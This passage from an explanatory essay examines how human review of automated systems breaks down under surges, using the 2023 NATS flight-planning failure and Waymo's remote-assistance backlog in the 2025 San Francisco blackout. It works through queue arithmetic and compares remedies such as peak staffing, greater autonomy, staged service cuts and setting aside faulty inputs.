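All this took about 20 seconds. The backup mainly covered hardware faults, so it did not protect against this common-cause failure. The system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018, and NATS found that six features had to occur together to cause the fault. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer's programmers missed the relevant logic, and testing did not catch the omission.

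Staff then had to enter flight data by hand. They could handle about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with a typical 800 in a busy period. The seven terminals and the people trained to use them were normally needed only for the few plans the software rejected. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, but it was going out of date, so the staff concentrated on aircraft already in the air.

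NATS and Eurocontrol limited flights to match what staff could handle. From 11:00 they allowed 360 an hour across British airspace, then 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00. They lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. No safety incident resulted, and about 75% of planned flights operated. But the failure affected more than 700,000 people, some for days, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. The default kept flights safe, but its designers had not provided enough staff to keep the service going.

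Engineers also struggled with the handover. The specialist on call needed an hour and a half to reach the site. The team followed its escalation rules, so it did not call a design expert for more than three hours or the manufacturer for more than four. The fault log did not show which plan had caused the shutdown. That plan was still at the front of the queue, so the system shut down again each time the engineers reconnected it. The manufacturer's engineers found the solution about 30 minutes after NATS called them, and automatic processing resumed at 14:32. The CAA's review also found that no single person had been in charge of the incident.

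### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog.

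In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose well above normal. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and some stops had other causes, such as traffic. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

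The backlog spread to the emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes 31 calls from the city's emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totaled more than two and a half hours, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move another stopped car before more crews could get in. Dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual because of the blackout.

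Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The evidence mostly supports that view, since the cars crossed thousands of dark traffic signals. But waiting in the road for an answer was also a design choice. According to Smith, a car arguably shouldn't count as highly automated if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't.

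Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there need less confirmation. In March 2026, it told city supervisors that it had created a system for prioritising operational problems.

California adopted stricter rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials electronically order cars out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that CPUC staff approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August. They had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions and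 accepted its answer as responsive, but they made no finding on the blackout. The CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), from September, covers matters such as permits, exemptions and airports.

Stalled cars were still a problem on 4 July 2026, when Waymo's cars again contributed to gridlock as more than 100,000 people came to see San Francisco's fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor cited reports that manual overrides "did not work as designed". Marking a region as having a blackout would not help much with a crowd.

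### How a queue grows

A handover can work well for years and then fail within minutes if requests start arriving faster than reviewers can answer them. Suppose ten reviewers answer requests from a fleet of 1,000 machines, and each clears one request a minute, for a total of 10. Demand is normally 4 requests a minute, so there is almost never a wait. If an unusual event raises demand to 20 a minute, the queue grows by 10 requests every minute.

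| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 60 | 600 | 60 minutes |

If each request concerned an overloaded line with a two-minute limit, the handover would already be failing two minutes into the surge. Even if demand returned to 4 requests a minute after an hour, the reviewers would shorten the queue by only 6 requests a minute and need another 100 minutes to clear it.

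Average demand does not reveal this danger. One such hour in a year raises the yearly average only from 4 requests a minute to about 4.002, so a manager who looked at the average would think ten reviewers were more than enough.

The surge happens because one event causes many machines to send requests at once. If 1,000 machines sent requests independently, at an average of 4 a minute in total, a minute with 20 or more requests would occur about once in 190 years. Requests sent during a blackout or an ice storm are also harder to review, so each may take longer. If each took two minutes instead of one, the ten reviewers would clear only 5 requests a minute, and the queue would grow by 15 a minute.

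Waiting can also create more requests. Smith noted that some of the stopped Waymo cars were blocking others, and that a poor system for sorting requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Answering requests in the order they arrive may be inefficient if the car at the front of a jam was the last to ask.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If a quarter of those cars needed help at once, each assistant would have about 11 requests. Outsiders can't calculate how close Waymo's assistants usually are to their limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on 2026 letters from seven driverless-vehicle companies, reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

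### Ways to prevent a backlog

Staffing for the peak is the simplest remedy. In the example, the company would need more than 20 reviewers, who would be idle for over 80% of an ordinary day. NATS estimated that restoring 80% of its automatic capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff during the busiest seven months and cost £10.75 million a year. Given the cost of the 2023 failure, the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented a similar failure every seven to nine years. NATS also expected more data-entry errors because so many people would be typing. The CAA's reviewers agreed that the full expansion was not justified, but recommended matching the availability of skilled engineers to air traffic levels. Bainbridge's objection also applies, because staff who wait for a rare emergency get little practice unless someone arranges it.

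A second remedy is to let the system make more decisions itself. If the machines in the example settled 60% of the surge without asking, the reviewers would receive 8 requests a minute and no backlog would form. Waymo chose this remedy when it gave its cars information about power cuts. It is reasonable for a situation that the company now understands and the cars already handled well. It is much riskier in an unfamiliar situation, because the system asked for help when its judgement was in doubt, so fewer requests would mean more unchecked mistakes.

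Companies can also reduce service in steps, as NATS and Eurocontrol did with their flight limits. This lowers demand without requiring people or software to make harder decisions. It has to start early, because aircraft in the air still have to land and taxis on the road still have to reach a place to stop. San Francisco received the most reports of stopped cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. As a first step, a company could stop accepting new trips when the expected wait passes, for example, 30 seconds. But a grid operator can reduce service only by disconnecting customers, so its steps need written priorities like those required for load shedding.

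The British failure suggests a fourth remedy, which is to set aside one bad input and carry on with the rest. NATS said its system had not done this because the software could not tell whether the fault affected one plan or many, and could not finish the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. The manufacturer added that later messages amend earlier ones, so losing a plan could corrupt the updates to it. These are real difficulties, but they don't justify giving the backup the same plan that had just shut down the main system. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have ruled this out.

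As a compromise, the system could set aside the first faulty plan for a person to examine and shut down only if several more failed within a few minutes. A grid controller could treat a single strange sensor reading the same way. This would not help much in an ice storm, when many readings are strange because the grid really has changed.

None of these remedies guarantees that somebody will answer in time. A lost connection, which probably caused the Wuhan stoppage, can make every reviewer unreachable at once. Designers therefore have to specify what the system does while it waits. Several of the companies that replied to Markey said their vehicles are often designed to reach a safer condition, typically by pulling off the road, if they cannot contact a remote assistant in time. On the invented grid, the monitor could alert an operator as soon as the line overloads and start the fallback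 controller if nobody has responded after 90 seconds. The operator could still take over later, and the line would already be cooling by then.
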